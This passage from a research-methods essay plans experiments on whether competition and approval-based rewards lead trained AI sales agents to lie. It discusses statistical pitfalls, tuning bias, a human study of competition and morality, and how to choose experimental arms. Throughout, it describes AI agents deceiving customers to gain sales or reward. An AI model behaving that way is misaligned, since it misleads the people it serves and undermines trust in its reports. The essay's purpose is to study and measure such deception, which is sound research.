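A four-arm experiment has six pairwise comparisons. With five measures of deception, that makes 30 tests. If all the true effects were zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 79% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still much too high for a researcher to present the most striking result as the finding.

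Preregistration helps if the plan names one main comparison and fixes the measure of deception, the scale, the number of runs and how to handle runs that fail or find an exploit. Other analyses can still be reported as exploratory. If three comparisons are equally important, a simple correction is to test each at a significance level of one third of 5%. Detecting a 6-point effect then takes about 37 runs per arm instead of 28.

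The plan should also include a rule for when to stop adding runs. A researcher who adds runs until the difference is significant at the 5% level will get a false positive more than 5% of the time when there is no real difference.

Tuning can introduce a bias before the main experiment starts. Researchers usually try several learning rates and other settings and keep those that earn the most reward. Suppose they try 20 combinations for the competitive arm because it is unstable, and 5 for the other. Even if all the combinations were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 20 would on average score 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of 5. If the settings differ in quality, the extra search produces more strongly optimised agents in the competitive arm, and these may deceive more for that reason alone.

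Each arm should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts, drawn from the same range of settings. Noukhovitch and colleagues did this when they tried 100 combinations at each level of conflict. Copying the best settings from one arm to the other would not make the comparison fairer, since they may suit only the arm that produced them. Experimenters should not choose settings based on how much deception they produce. The main experiment also needs fresh runs, because the best pilot runs did well partly by chance.

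Adjusting for final performance may make competition appear to affect lying when it doesn't, because both competition and lying can change sales. Many researchers will still want to adjust if competitive agents end up selling more, since comparing only agents with equal sales seems fair.

In an invented example, competition makes sellers more skilled but doesn't change how often they lie. Skill brings in 50 sales without a rival and 60 with one. In both conditions, lie rates vary from 0% to 20% across runs, and each percentage point of lying adds one sale. Among runs that end with 65 sales, sellers without a rival lie 15% of the time and sellers with a rival lie 5% of the time. Comparing only these runs makes competition appear to reduce lying by 10 percentage points, because the less skilled sellers had to lie more to reach the same total.

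The adjustment can also hide a real effect. If competition leads agents to lie and the lies raise sales, comparing agents with equal sales removes part of the effect of competition on lying.

The relation between signalling and success may even reverse from one arm to another. In the experiment with five levels of relatedness, Mitri and colleagues found that signalling frequency correlated with performance at −0.49 among unrelated robots and 0.88 among identical ones. The same adjustment for performance would therefore shift the two groups' signalling rates in opposite directions.

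Researchers can safely adjust for anything fixed before training, such as the starting model's lie rate on the same products. To test whether stronger optimisation explains the difference, they can vary optimisation directly, for example by adding an arm in which agents without a rival are trained for longer.

### Forty-five tests of the same question

These precautions all apply within a single environment and don't establish how far its result holds elsewhere. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments with people. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one competitive condition and one control condition. The organisers randomly chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs and, after 45 teams delivered working software, randomly assigned 18,123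 participants to those 45 designs, about 400 to each.

The teams interpreted the question in different ways. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned £0.10 for each. In the competitive condition, they earned another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, so cheating could help them win. In another design, people first did a dull task with sliders, and in the competitive condition the best of 25 won £10. Participants then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity, which couldn't affect who won.

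Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027), less than half the size of the 0.2 effect that researchers usually call small.

Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. When sampling error is included, the result of a randomly chosen design could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.477 to 0.308.

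Other teams' ratings of a design's quality did not predict its result. Three features that the researchers coded afterwards (the kind of moral behaviour, whether winning paid money, and whether behaving badly could help someone win) explained only 6.4% of the variation in results between designs. The researchers warn that they had little power to detect differences between kinds of design.

Huber and colleagues also say that a single design, even with a huge sample, would have 80% power only for effects of at least 0.302. That figure appears to be too low. It equals 2.8 times 0.108, the average sampling error with about 400 people, but sampling error would nearly disappear in a huge sample. Using the variation between designs instead gives 2.8 × 0.169 = 0.47. This correction strengthens their argument, because a single design would then be even less informative about the general question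 than they claim. By the same arithmetic, detecting an average effect of 0.086 would take about 42 designs of 400 people each.

Uneven dropout may account for a little of the spread. Overall, 7.9% of people left the competitive condition early and 8.6% left the control condition, not a significant difference. But four designs showed signs of uneven dropout, and the estimate for the other 41 was −0.066. In AI experiments, the equivalent is a training run that crashes or never learns. A researcher who replaces these runs without reporting it may bias the result if they are more common in one condition.

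One team found a possible reason for the small average. In its number-guessing game, only the losers became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations (The Conversation, 2023). The analysis was exploratory and the team had not replicated it. An AI experiment could test the idea by giving randomly chosen sellers a poor starting position. Comparing sellers that happened to fall behind with the others wouldn't be enough, since their honesty may have put them behind.

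Results from experiments with people don't predict how large the effect will be in trained agents. But AI researchers have at least as much freedom to design an environment as researchers who study people, and the sales, bidding and resource games already differ in who loses from a lie, whether anyone can check it and how long the agents have to learn.

Suppose the effect of competition has a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 6 points across environments, and that runs vary by 8 points as before. A researcher can do 56 runs. The table shows how uncertain the estimate of the average effect would be under two plans.

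| Plan | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One environment, 28 runs per arm | 6.4 points |
| Four environments, 7 runs per arm in each | 3.7 points |

The second plan uses the same amount of training and gives a much better estimate of the general effect of competition, but seven runs per arm are too few to establish the effect in any one environment. Four environments also give only a rough idea of how much the effect varies. They should differ in ways that might matter, such as whether the receiver is a customer or the rival. Four versions of the same sales game with different products would probably give similar results just because the games are so alike.

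Robot research has made a small start on this. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review, describes experiments by Waibel, Floreano and Keller in which robots pushed tokens to a nest. Unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens they could move alone, while related robots helped each other push large ones, even though this left the helpers worse off. Relatedness changed behaviour in a second task, but that task tested cooperation rather than signalling, so it doesn't confirm the result with the blue lights.

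### Choosing arms on a small budget

A researcher with a limited budget can build the experiment around the four arms that cross rival with reward. They should also measure the starting model, which costs almost nothing because it needs no training.

An experiment with four arms can be as precise as one with two. The table shows the smallest effects that 60 runs could detect with 80% power if runs vary by 8 points.

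| Effect | Two arms of 30 runs | Four arms of 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rival, under one particular reward | 5.8 points | 8.2 points |
| Rival, averaged over both rewards | Not measured | 5.8 points |
| Interaction of rival and reward | Not measured | 11.6 points |

Every run in the four-arm design helps to measure the effects of both the rival and the reward, so the average effect of the rival is as easy to detect as in the two-arm design. If the researcher cares about only one reward, the two-arm design is better.

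A researcher who can run only two arms should give both the same reward and vary only the rival. With the approval reward, this design would detect the 18-point effect in the invented example, but it would not show that the effect falls to 6 points when the reward stops favouring lies. With 12 runs in total, the smallest detectable effect is about 13 points, so the experiment is a pilot, and failing to find an effect would be only weak evidence that there is none.

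Leaving out an arm leaves a particular question open.

| Arm left out | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|
| Starting model, without further training | Whether training made deception more frequent |
| No rival, approval reward | Whether agents would have learnt to lie for approval anyway |
| Rival, true-outcome reward | Whether competition increases lying when the reward doesn't favour it |
| No rival, true-outcome reward | Whether the reward changes the effect of competition, and how much lying remains without either cause |
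| One seller, rated alone | Whether another agent's presence matters without rivalry |
| Scrambled messages, with and without a rival | Whether lies spread because receivers act on them |
| Fully informed receivers, with and without a rival | Whether lies depend on what the receiver can't see |
| Competitive prompt, independent rewards | Whether describing a contest is enough |
| Intermediate levels of conflict | Whether deception peaks when interests partly conflict |

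Closing the channel or informing the receivers takes two more arms under one reward and four under both. These arms help explain an effect once someone has found it. If money remains after the core four arms, it is probably better spent on a second environment, since an explanation is of limited use if the effect occurs in only one simulated market.
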